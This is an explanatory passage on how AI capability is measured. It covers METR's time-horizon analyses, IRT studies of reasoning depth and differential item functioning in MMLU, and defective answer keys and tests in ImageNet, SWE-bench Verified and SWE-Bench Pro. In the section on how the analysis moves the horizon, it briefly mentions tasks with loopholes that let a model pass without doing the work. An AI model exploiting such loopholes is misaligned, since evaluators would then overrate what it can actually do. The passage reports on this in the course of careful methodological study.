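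A standard error based on the model's answers leaves out errors in the human times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included the uncertainty in human times when estimating the horizons, which widened the intervals by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all horizons equally doesn't affect their growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which could affect the growth rate.

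### How the analysis moves the horizon

In a March 2026 note, METR tested how much its results depend on its analysis methods. It had just corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty on steep slopes, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The note focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon. The table shows rounded results, some calculated from the percentage changes in the note.

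| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fit | 12 h | 1 h 10 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 h | over 2 h |
| Same slope for all models | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 35 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 10 min | 50 min |
| Adjustment for noise in human times | 7 h 40 min | 1 h 15 min |

Counting every short task as solved improves the model's record but cuts its 50% horizon by three hours. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower. The shallower curve takes longer to fall to 50%, so failures on trivial tasks *raise* the 50% horizon. They also lower the 80% horizon, because the shallower curve drops below 80% sooner.

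Using one slope for all models gave the best predictions for groups of tasks left out of the fit. This suggests that there is too little data to estimate a separate slope for each model.

The fall on private tasks comes mostly from leaving out RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's own simple checks found no sign of memorisation, which could otherwise explain the strong performance. METR suspects that the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result.

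The adjustment for noise in human times is the most uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual working times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the estimates made without a completed human attempt fall within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are the most likely to have overestimated lengths, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To correct for this, METR added noise to the times, measured how the horizon changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. But in repeated simulations, doubling the noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

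As a simpler check, METR capped all task lengths at eight hours, which lowered recent 50% horizons by 10–15%. Some horizons stayed above eight hours, which METR takes as a sign that badly overestimated task lengths do not explain the long horizons. That is fair, but a horizon above the cap also means that the model solves more than half of the longest tasks, so the exact figure depends on the shape of the curve.

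All of these alternatives stay inside the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. They all lower the 50% horizon, so their errors don't cancel. Combining private tasks with the noise adjustment gives 5 hours 20 minutes, almost at the bottom of the interval.

Very high reliability levels are even harder to measure. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them defective. If scoring mistakes make 2% of the tasks at every length impossible, even a perfect model succeeds only 98% of the time, so it does not reach 99% at any length and its 99% horizon is zero. The same defects would shorten horizons at lower reliability levels much less. On a curve with a slope of 0.6, the 50% horizon would fall by about 7% and the 80% horizon by about 16%.

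METR tries to remove artefacts of this kind. When it expanded the suite, it revised or dropped tasks with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. It also checks whether models had enough tokens to finish, one of the points in dispute over Apple's puzzles.

### Tasks of equal length that differ in difficulty

GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, which means it succeeds on roughly half of its attempts across tasks that take humans about that long. The success rate varies widely between individual tasks. METR found that, among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solves about a third, never solves another third and has mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes humans evidently leaves out much of what makes it hard for GPT-5.

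In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examined how a task's difficulty relates to the time humans need for it, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 language models. METR assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve in which difficulty could rise at varying rates but never fall, and they let tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Longer tasks within the flat range are only slightly harder, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

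A flat stretch also makes horizons imprecise. Suppose difficulty rises by only 0.3 logits between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A standard error of 0.40 logits in ability would be larger than that rise, so chance alone could move a model's estimated horizon from 2 minutes to 30. More tasks would reduce the error in ability, but even a small remaining error would produce a large error in minutes.

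The new method mainly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. Some of their new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the flat stretch is no reason to doubt recent horizons in particular. The new method predicted success on groups of tasks left out of the fit better on average by all twelve measures, but the advantage for most individual models was too small to distinguish from chance.

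Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's published horizons, after rescaling, match their estimates of model ability almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996. The published horizons match these estimates more closely than they match the horizons from the new method. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how capable models have become, even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong.

Differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length matter more at an 80% success rate than at 50%. Suppose half the tasks of a certain length are two logits harder than average and half two logits easier. A model with an 80% chance of solving a task of average difficulty would solve 97% of the easier tasks and 35% of the harder ones, or 66% overall. To reach 80% overall, it would need tasks about 1.1 logits easier. At 50% the two halves balance, so a model with a 50% chance on a task of average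 difficulty would also solve 50% overall.

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated the size of this effect with an IRT model in which human time explains only part of a task's difficulty and the rest varies randomly between tasks. METR had reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Moss's model gives 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but only 0.8 minutes for a task picked at random. Moss therefore argued that METR overstates 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten.

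Researchers connected with METR disputed this in the comments. METR fits its curve to all the tasks of each length together, so the hard ones already pull the curve down, and Moss conceded that the published figure is not the horizon for an average task. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as *long* as the published ones. The statistician thought the difference probably arose because Moss counts errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty, which exaggerates the spread. GPT-5's results show that some of the variation between tasks is real, but the 80% horizon depends heavily on how much of it comes from badly estimated times.

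### Failure rates within a task

METR's success rate falls as tasks get longer, much as a survival curve falls as fewer patients remain alive after each year of an illness. One explanation could be that each minute of work carries a certain risk of failure. Zhao recounts that Toby Ord observed in 2025 that a constant risk per minute of human time fitted METR's data well, then concluded in 2026 from later fits that the risk falls as a task goes on. That would mean agents become more dependable the further they get into a task. But METR's curve compares different tasks, and a mixture of tasks can produce the same pattern even if the risk stays constant within each one.

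This is the effect, described in the previous section, of averaging over unequal items. Most successes on long tasks come from the easier ones, so the pooled success rate falls more slowly than it would under a single constant risk, and the risk appears to fall with time.

Zhao works out which explanations fit a given success curve. In this analysis, each task has its own level of risk, and a number k describes how that risk changes during the task. The risk falls if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1 and rises if k is above 1. A success curve with slope β is compatible with any k of at least β. If β is below 1, the risk could therefore be falling, constant or rising, and more data of the same kind wouldn't show which. If β is exactly 1, the risk could be constant or rising, and if β is above 1, it must be rising. A slope below 1 means that the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the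 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon, so the risk could be falling, constant or rising.

Running the same task twice provides more information. To succeed both times, the agent has to survive the task's total risk twice. If the risk is constant, this is as hard as completing one task twice as long. If the risk rises during the task, doubling the task's length more than doubles its total risk, so the equivalent single task is less than twice as long. In general, the equivalent task is 2^(1/k) times as long. The table applies this to tasks at the 50% horizon, with a slope of 0.6.

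| Risk during a task | Equivalent single task | Chance that both runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.8) | 2.4 times as long | 37% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 2 times as long | 40% |
| Rising (k = 2) | 1.4 times as long | 45% |

Agents in METR's data are fairly consistent from run to run. Nguyen and Fithian report that repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent and success depended only on the model and the human time. Zhao used this consistency to estimate k and found no clear evidence of falling risk. The evidence for rising risk is suggestive at best. Many of the estimates for models with horizons of at least 100 minutes pointed to rising risk. When Zhao compared only runs from separate batches, the estimates pointed to rising risk for all five such models on METR's older set of tasks, but for only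 three of five on the newer set. When Zhao used only tasks with measured human times from the newer set, none of the ten models clearly showed rising risk.

Even a precise estimate of k would describe what happens within a task only if the first part of a long task behaves like a short task. Suppose an agent completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of two-hour tasks. It may get through the first hour of the two-hour tasks 80% of the time, then have a 62.5% chance of getting through the second, which would mean that it gets worse as it goes on. Or the two-hour tasks may be harder from the start, with a 71% chance of success in each hour and no deterioration, which would also produce about 50% success overall.

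Zhao proves that if the final results are compatible with the assumption, no analysis of them can show that it is false. The evaluator has to check progress partway through, and here a check after one hour would show either 80% or 71% of runs still on course. The assumption failed in Zhao's paired experiments with arithmetic chains, because models made more mistakes on the same early steps when the task was longer. Nobody knows whether this also happens in METR's software tasks. Even a steeply falling horizon curve therefore can't establish an excess decline on its own.

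### After May 2026

The last model METR added to the 228-task chart was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026. METR then noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

METR replaced that endpoint on 20 November 2026 with a new round of evaluations by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take people much longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Citing The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models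 can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

A working week is about 40 hours, well beyond the longest task in the old suite, so the new tasks provide the first data in that range. The precision of the new horizons depends on how many tasks are near that length and how many of those have measured human times. A month before the update, Nguyen and Fithian warned that the relationship between human time and difficulty might not stay roughly linear for tasks longer than a day. If it flattens there, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, a small gain in ability would produce a large jump in the horizon.

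## Reasoning depth in MMLU: guessing and measurement invariance

A model that can't do one of METR's tasks fails it, but on a multiple-choice test it gets some questions right by luck. This changes how its scores fall as the questions get harder. MMLU has 14,042 four-option questions in 57 subjects, so blind guessing scores about 25%.

In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) fitted the two-parameter IRT model to about 14 million answers from 1,000 open-weight models. They asked, among other things, whether stronger models lose more than weaker ones as reasoning depth grows. A simple analysis suggests that they lose much more, but guessing would produce much the same result.

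### Estimating depth from the text

Nobody has counted the reasoning steps in every MMLU question, so Paquin and Jain wrote a program that estimates reasoning depth from the wording. It parses each question, keeps the words that stand for an operation and gives each a weight between 0 and 5. For example, a logical "and" gets 1 and a causal conditional gets 4. The program then links words that depend on each other, including across sentences that mention the same thing. The depth is the total weight along the heaviest chain.

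This measure is a rough substitute for the number of dependent steps. "What is the last digit of 7 to the power of 100?" takes several steps but contains few operation words. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the measure had a correlation of only 0.155 with the number of calculation steps after controlling for prompt length. On the harder MATH problems, with the same control, it didn't track human difficulty ratings at all. Random error in a measure of depth usually makes the effect of depth look smaller than it is, so a weak result here doesn't show that real depth matters little.

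### How guessing hides the losses of weak models

Paquin and Jain used the 3,153 STEM questions to calculate how fast each model's log-odds of a right answer fell as depth increased. The slopes correlated with ability at −0.77, meaning that stronger models tended to have steeper falls.

Weak models already score close to 25%, so they have almost no room to fall. Suppose the deep items are exactly one logit harder than the shallow ones for every model. With a 25% guessing rate, the scores would be:

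| Ability minus difficulty on shallow items | Score on shallow items | Score on deep items | Apparent loss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 80% | 0.95 |
| 0 | 63% | 45% | 0.70 |
| −2 | 34% | 29% | 0.25 |
| −4 | 26% | 26% | 0.04 |

Depth costs all four models the same, but the apparent loss is more than 20 times larger for the strongest than for the weakest.

To see how much of the correlation could come from guessing, Paquin and Jain ran the same analysis on answers simulated from a three-parameter model with a 25% guessing rate and no extra effect of depth on strong models.

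| Models included | Real answers | Simulated answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | −0.77 | −0.90 |
| Without the weakest quarter | −0.51 | −0.36 |
| Without the weakest half | −0.40 | −0.12 |

The correlation across all 1,000 models is therefore not evidence that depth hurts strong models more, because guessing alone would produce an even stronger correlation. Guessing explains much less among the better half of the models, so something else must account for part of the −0.40 correlation there.

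Paquin and Jain then included guessing in the model itself:

P = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + exp(−η)), where η = a(θ − b) + (γ₀ + γ₁θ)W

W is depth in standard deviations. γ₀ is the effect of depth on a model of average ability, estimated at −0.300, and γ₁ is how that effect changes with ability, estimated at −0.086. One standard deviation of depth therefore lowers the logit by 0.30 for an average model and by 0.39 for a model one unit above average. If the better model would otherwise have a 62.5% chance of answering a question correctly, the additional reduction of 0.086 logits lowers that chance by about 1.6 percentage points.

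Even this small effect may not reflect reasoning. Multiplying out the formula gives θ a coefficient of a + γ₁W, so a negative γ₁ is mathematically the same as lower discrimination on deeper items, meaning that they separate strong models from weak ones less well. This might happen because strong models reason worse at depth, but wrong answer keys or ambiguous wording on the deeper items would have the same effect.

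The 25% guessing rate is also an assumption. If weak models can rule out two implausible options on an item, their guessing rate on it is 50%, and guessing rates that vary with depth would bias γ₁. Paquin and Jain caution that their 95% interval for γ₁, −0.093 to −0.079, understates the uncertainty.

### The cost in precision

Guessing also makes ability estimates less precise, especially on hard items. Without guessing, 25 items three logits above a model's ability give a standard error of 0.94 logits, the same as 25 items three logits below it. A 25% guessing rate raises the standard error on the hard items to 2.67 logits.

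The model would get about 29% of these hard items right, and five out of six of its right answers would be guesses. Each item provides an eighth of the information it would without guessing, according to the three-parameter information formula in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* Reducing the standard error to 0.40 would therefore take about 1,100 items, compared with 138 without guessing.

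On items that are three logits too easy, the same guessing rate raises the standard error only from 0.94 to 1.09. A multiple-choice benchmark can therefore measure a strong model on easy questions much better than a weak model on hard ones. When a weak model's score levels off near 25%, the evaluator can tell that its ability is low, but not how low or whether the score would have kept falling.

### Levels of measurement invariance

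The analysis so far has assumed measurement invariance between the models. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the formal definition that Meredith proposed in 1993:

F(X | θ, g) = F(X | θ)

F is the distribution of the score X, θ is ability, and g is the group. Once ability is known, knowing the group should not help predict the score. The groups can still have different average scores if their abilities differ.

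Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers cannot assume measurement invariance between language models. MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so fine-tuning a model on legal text could raise its overall score without making it more capable in general. The fine-tuned model would be more likely to answer the law questions correctly than other models of equal general ability.

Researchers usually test invariance in stages, which Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, review. The standard version assumes that the score on each item rises in a straight line with ability:

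X = ν + λθ + ε

The intercept ν is the expected score at θ = 0, the loading λ is how much the score rises with each unit of ability, and ε is random error. Each level of invariance requires more of these to be equal in all groups.

| Level | What has to be equal | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which ability | Nothing yet |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How ability varies with other measures |
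| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average ability |
| Strict | The error variances as well | The same as at the scalar level |

Suppose models in one family score 50 + 10θ on a set of questions, where θ is ability, while models in a second family score 50 + 5θ. The loadings, 10 and 5, differ, so metric invariance fails. An extra unit of ability adds ten points in the first family but only five in the second, so anything that improves ability, such as more training, would seem to help the second family half as much.

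If the second family instead scores 42 + 10θ, metric invariance holds but scalar invariance fails. An evaluator can compare the effect of training in the two families, but the second family will look 0.8 units less able than it is. An evaluator needs scalar invariance to claim that one family has lower average ability on deep problems than another.

To test each level, the analyst first fits the model with separate values for each group, then forces the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts. If the fit gets noticeably worse at one of these steps, that level of invariance doesn't hold. With large samples, a significance test rejects invariance even when the differences are trivial, so many analysts use the comparative fit index (CFI), an overall measure of fit. They accept the stricter level if the CFI drops by no more than about 0.01.

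Full invariance is rare in survey data. Some researchers accept partial invariance, in which at least two items have equal loadings and intercepts in every group, but Leitgöb and colleagues report that simulation studies give conflicting results on whether that is enough.

A benchmark's items may not measure a single ability, which can cause problems even before groups are compared. In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave 1,100 medical questions on 11 topics to 71 language models. They kept only the 645 questions whose answers were sufficiently related to one common factor for their topic.

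### Differential item functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel test

For items scored right or wrong, item response theory replaces the straight line with a curve. Discrimination corresponds to the loading, and difficulty to the intercept. An item that breaks invariance shows differential item functioning (DIF). Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, distinguish uniform DIF, where the gap in log-odds between the groups is the same at every ability, from non-uniform DIF, where it changes with ability.

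The Mantel-Haenszel test checks for DIF without fitting an IRT model. Mantel and Haenszel published it in 1959 for studies of disease, and *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) describes how it applies to exam questions. The tester groups people or models with similar total scores and compares their success on one item within each group. The table shows invented results for 200 models.

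| Total score on the benchmark | First family: correct on the item | Second family: correct on the item |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 24 of 60 (40%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Middle | 20 of 30 (67%) | 18 of 36 (50%) |
| High | 8 of 10 (80%) | 32 of 48 (67%) |
| All models | 52 of 100 (52%) | 54 of 100 (54%) |

At every total score, the first family does better on this item. The two families' overall success rates are nearly equal only because the second family has more high-scoring models.

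To combine the levels, the tester multiplies the first family's right answers by the second family's wrong answers at each level, divides by the number of models at that level, and adds the results to get 11.45. The same calculation with the first family's wrong answers and the second family's right answers gives 5.73. The ratio of the two sums is 2, so the first family has twice the odds of success as the second at the same total score, a difference of 0.69 logits.

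The Educational Testing Service (ETS), a US testing organisation, sorts items into three categories by the size of this difference. According to *Mantel-Haenszel DIF and PROX are Equivalent!*, category B starts at 0.43 logits and category C, the most serious, at 0.64, and the difference must also be statistically significant. The difference for the item in the table is large enough for C, but with only 200 models it narrowly misses significance at the usual 5% level, so the item would go into category A with the harmless items. With ten times as many models and the same percentages, it would be in C.

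Zieky (2003), in *A DIF Primer*, explains that an item flagged for DIF isn't necessarily unfair. If a maths test has many algebra questions and few geometry questions, matching on total score mostly matches people on algebra. The geometry questions may then show DIF because one group knows less geometry. Similarly, if a benchmark has many shallow items and few deep ones, the deep items could show DIF because one family of models really is worse at long reasoning.

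Items with DIF can also contaminate the matching score. ETS therefore runs the test once, recomputes the matching score without the items that showed large differences, and runs the test again. This helps when only a few items have DIF. The test can also miss non-uniform DIF, because differences in opposite directions at low and high scores may cancel out.

### Deep and shallow items are different items

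All these tests compare groups of test takers on the same items, but an evaluator studying depth wants to compare groups of items. Deep items can be harder than shallow ones without violating invariance, which allows items to differ in difficulty. There are three ways around this mismatch.

One approach is to test the items themselves by checking whether reasoning depth has the same relationship with difficulty in different parts of a benchmark. Paquin and Jain did this for STEM and non-STEM subjects.

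Another approach is to build short and long versions of the same problem from a template, so that they differ as little as possible except in depth. Zhao's arithmetic chains work this way. MMLU has no such pairs, and questions drawn from the same category are not matched closely enough. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* analyses an exam in which two groups of students answered different questions from the same categories. With one question as the anchor, almost all the others seemed to differ in difficulty between the groups, but with another anchor, only three differed much.

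The third option is to compare two groups of models on the whole benchmark, using shallow items as anchors and testing the deep items for DIF.

### When every deep item shifts together

Suppose that two families of models do equally well on shallow items, but the second family's log-odds are one logit lower on every deep item. At least two explanations fit these results perfectly:

| | Ability of the second family | Shallow items for the second family | Deep items for the second family |
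|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation 1 | Same as the first family | Same difficulty | One logit harder |
| Explanation 2 | One logit lower | One logit easier | Same difficulty |

The second explanation could be true if the second family had seen the shallow questions in training. In the one-parameter model, the log-odds of success are θ − b. Lowering both θ for every model in a family and b for every item they answer by one logit leaves every predicted score unchanged, so more data of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is right. Wallin and Huang show that predicted scores also stay unchanged when items differ in discrimination, provided each item's shift is proportional to its discrimination.

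The results establish that the deep items are one logit harder for the second family *relative to* the shallow ones, but not which kind of item has changed. If the benchmark contained only deep items, the whole shift would look like lower ability, and no item would show DIF.

Statisticians can choose between the explanations only by adding an assumption. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, pick the explanation with the smallest total amount of DIF. In the one-parameter model, this gives the right answer if more than half of the items have no DIF. The assumption is reasonable for an exam where reviewers expect a few bad questions.

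The method's result depends on how many deep and shallow items the benchmark has, even if the models' success rates on each kind of item stay the same. With eight shallow items and two deep ones, the method attributes the shift to the deep items. With two shallow items and eight deep ones, the second family appears less able, and the shallow items appear unusually easy for that family.

Trustworthy anchors would settle this, but they would not show why the deep items are harder for the second family. That family might reason worse over many steps, or a length limit might cut off more of its long answers. Distinguishing the two requires a rerun with a higher limit.

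### STEM against non-STEM

Paquin and Jain's item-side test uses nine features of each question's text, including depth, grammatical complexity, word rarity and the share of words that belong to names. The researchers estimated how each feature relates to difficulty in STEM subjects and in the other subjects, then tested whether the nine relationships were the same in both groups.

| Treatment of the questions | p-value for all nine features together |
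|---|---|
| Every question independent | 2 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| Questions grouped into 57 subjects, with corrected standard errors | 0.0009 |
| Questions grouped into 57 subjects, with resampling by subject | 0.060 |

Questions in one subject share topics, sources and style, so the 14,042 questions are not independent. On the strictest test, the difference between STEM and non-STEM subjects in how text relates to difficulty just misses the usual 5% threshold. Paquin and Jain still conclude that the relationship differs, but the evidence is stronger for one feature than for all nine together. Questions with a higher share of names were harder in STEM but not elsewhere (p = 0.014 after correction for testing nine features).

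Each unit of reasoning depth added 0.060 to an item's estimated difficulty in STEM and 0.062 in the other subjects. The audit therefore found no sign that depth, at least as this program measures it, affects difficulty differently in the two halves of MMLU.

The features are also weak predictors of difficulty in general. Together they predict about 7% of the variation in difficulty among STEM questions and 4% among the rest. A question's subject alone predicts about 12% in each half.

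Of the 50 models with the highest overall scores, 22% drop out of the top 50 when only STEM questions count. Paquin and Jain found an average dropout of 22.4% when they used randomly chosen blocks of subjects instead. Any ranking based on a smaller group of subjects would apparently reshuffle the models about as much, so the audit's practical warning is weaker than it sounds.

Paquin and Jain also ran the Mantel-Haenszel test on families of models, using 319 Llama models as the reference group and matching on ten levels of ability. The share of questions in category B or C was 43% for Mixtral, 45% for Solar and 30% for Yi. In each comparison, the share was about seven percentage points higher in STEM than in other subjects. They didn't compare deep questions with shallow ones, so it is still unclear whether depth affects some families more than others.

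### The same problems in other languages

A maths problem and its translation match more closely than two items from different subjects, because they should need the same reasoning steps. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* tested 102 language models on MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems in English and ten other languages. It used 63 problems as anchors and tested the other 187 for differential item functioning (DIF) relative to English.

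On average, 48% of the tested problems showed DIF, ranging from 34% to 63% across languages. Swahili and Telugu had the highest rates. Because the study set aside the most stable quarter of the problems as anchors, 48% overstates the rate for the benchmark as a whole. If none of the anchors had DIF, about 36% of all 250 problems would be affected.

The study found that the tested problems shifted in difficulty by an average of 1.14 logits, up or down, after adjusting for each language's overall difficulty. Some of this is estimation error, because errors in either direction increase an average of absolute shifts. The shift is still large compared with the MMLU audit, where one standard deviation more depth lowers an average model's performance by 0.30 logits, though the two scales aren't strictly comparable. Problems with the same number of steps can evidently differ substantially in difficulty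 for language models.

On a translated version of MMLU, 32% of the tested questions showed differential item functioning (DIF). STEM had the highest rate of the six subject areas, at 45%, even though difficulty rankings were more consistent across languages in science than in other subjects. A stable ranking doesn't rule out DIF, because questions can keep their order while the differences in difficulty between them change.

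### A thousand models, fifty families

Both studies rely on open models from public leaderboards, and many of these models are closely related. The 1,000 models in the MMLU audit include only 869 distinct ones, which come from 50 combinations of base model family and size. Sühr and colleagues likewise note that many of the roughly 4,500 models on a leaderboard derive from a few pre-trained ones.

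Statistical tests usually treat each model as an independent respondent. But if a base model never learned a certain fact, its fine-tuned versions will probably all miss the same question, and the test will count one gap in knowledge many times. If 1,000 models form 50 groups of 20, and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.5 after allowing for ability, they would estimate a success rate only about as precisely as 95 independent models.

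Paquin and Jain repeated their analysis of depth and ability on the 869 distinct models, and the correlations changed by no more than 0.002. They conclude that duplicates inflate statistical significance but not the size of the effect. Their conclusion is convincing for exact copies, but many of the remaining models share a base model.

Difficulty estimates can also look more reliable than they are when the models are related. When Paquin and Jain split the 1,000 models into two random halves, the difficulties estimated from each half correlated at 0.99, but both halves contained models from the same families. When they compared 99 early models, such as Pythia and Llama 2, with 606 more recent ones, the correlation fell to 0.83. Estimation error explains only part of that drop, so some questions probably changed in relative difficulty between the early and recent models.

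## Wrong answer keys among the hardest questions

Some easy MMLU questions get high difficulty estimates only because their answer keys are wrong. Paquin and Jain cite a 2025 analysis that put the benchmark's label error rate at 6.49%.

Defective items, meaning those with a wrong answer key, an ambiguous question or no solution, are likely to be more common among the hardest questions. Fewer people can check an answer about the energy levels of a semiconductor than one to a school arithmetic problem, so a mistake in the key is more likely to go unnoticed. Benchmark builders also often keep the questions that current models get wrong, which can retain defective items along with hard ones. Even a capable model can be marked wrong because the key is wrong or the question has no solution, as with the largest River Crossing puzzles in Apple's study.

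### A 16-point fall with no change in ability

Suppose a model solves 90% of valid items, easy or hard, and the scorer always marks it wrong on defective ones. If 2% of the easy items and 20% of the hard items are defective, the model scores 0.98 × 90%, or about 88%, on the easy set and 0.80 × 90%, or 72%, on the hard set. The score falls by about 16 points even though the model solves the same share of valid items in both sets.

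Wrong answer keys lower stronger models' scores more. A model that solves 30% of valid items would fall only 5 points, from 29% to 24%. In log-odds, the stronger model loses 1.1 and the weaker one 0.3, so an evaluator could easily conclude that strong models have special trouble with hard questions.

An evaluator who knows the share of defective items can correct for them by dividing 72% by 0.80, which gives 90%. The correction depends on getting that share right. If the evaluator thought only 10% of the hard items were defective, the corrected score would be 80%, and 10 points of the apparent 18-point decline from 90% to 72% would remain.

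### Keeping what the models get wrong

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how much more common wrong labels are among the hardest photographs in ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. People have relabelled its 50,000 validation photographs twice. According to the more recent relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong overall, compared with 61% among the 1,892 photographs that all 66 classifiers in the main group got wrong.

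The share of wrong labels among the images that every classifier fails is πc/f, where π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, c is the fraction of wrongly labelled images that every classifier fails, and f is the same fraction for all images. Here f is 3.8%, which makes c about 21%. The same calculation gives only 1.7% for correctly labelled images.

ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark built from images that the model CLIP failed to classify in any of 324 zoomed crops. About half of its images come from ImageNet, and Guo found that 32% of these have no correct label among the accepted answers. ImageNet-A also started from classifier failures, but people then picked out clear images of single objects. An annotator who labelled 200 of its images without seeing model outputs could not decide 60 of them and found wrong labels in 10% of the rest, about the same rate as in ImageNet. Human checking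 may have removed the extra wrong labels, although the undecided images leave this uncertain.

Correcting the labels had less effect on ImageNet-Hard scores than the error rate suggests. When Guo accepted the relabelled classes as well as the original labels, the best model's accuracy on the ImageNet half rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. When only classes present in the picture counted, and images without an ImageNet class were left out, accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. The stricter scoring gave the model credit for some right answers but took away credit for matching wrong labels. A model can therefore be marked right on a defective item, although the example above assumed it would always be marked wrong.

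Many of the images were also truly difficult. Guo tested 36 other models on the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong, and their accuracy was 22%. On the 444 images where both relabellings found only the labelled class, accuracy was 44%, so the models still got more than half wrong.

*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) audited 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. On 695 of the items, all 12 models tested answered incorrectly. A manual check found that 27.8% of those, or about 193, were defective, though the rest may simply be hard.

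Checking only the questions that every model failed would have missed most of the defects. Yuan and colleagues first dropped items that models could often answer without the image or almost always got right. They then searched the remaining 8,831 for warning signs, such as most answers disagreeing with the key, and used five model judges and human reviewers to confirm 1,569 defective items. At most 193 of these were items that all 12 models had failed, so for nearly nine in ten, some model had given the key's answer at least once.

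*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used the same kind of screen on 73 multiple-choice statistics questions, checking by hand those that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two questions with wrong keyed answers, both from a high-school exam, and none among eight doctoral-level questions. These numbers are too small to establish a trend, but a more advanced exam doesn't necessarily have a less accurate answer key.

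### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

Programming benchmarks use automated tests instead of an answer key. In SWE-bench Verified, a model gets the description of a real software problem and must change the code to pass tests it cannot see. Human reviewers selected the benchmark's 500 problems for quality. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a further audit of 138 problems that the o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem.

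They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

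The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited problems, which were difficult for o3. At least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems (16%) therefore have faulty tests, and there may be more among the 362 that the audit didn't cover. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so faulty tests could account for much of the slowdown.

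That ceiling isn't strict, though. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one task, the tests required a parameter missing from the description, and the model mentioned in its reasoning that the parameter had appeared in a later version of the software. OpenAI takes this as a sign of contamination, meaning the model had seen benchmark material in training. Contamination can raise scores on the same items where defects lower them.

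OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, but only about 70% are sound, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the tests were too weak and accepted incomplete fixes, so removing them would lower scores.

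### Finding suspect items from the pattern of answers

When a four-option question has a wrong answer key, weak models guess and match the key about 25% of the time, while strong models find the correct answer and are nearly always marked wrong. Success therefore falls as ability rises, which gives the item a low or negative discrimination in an IRT model that allows such values.

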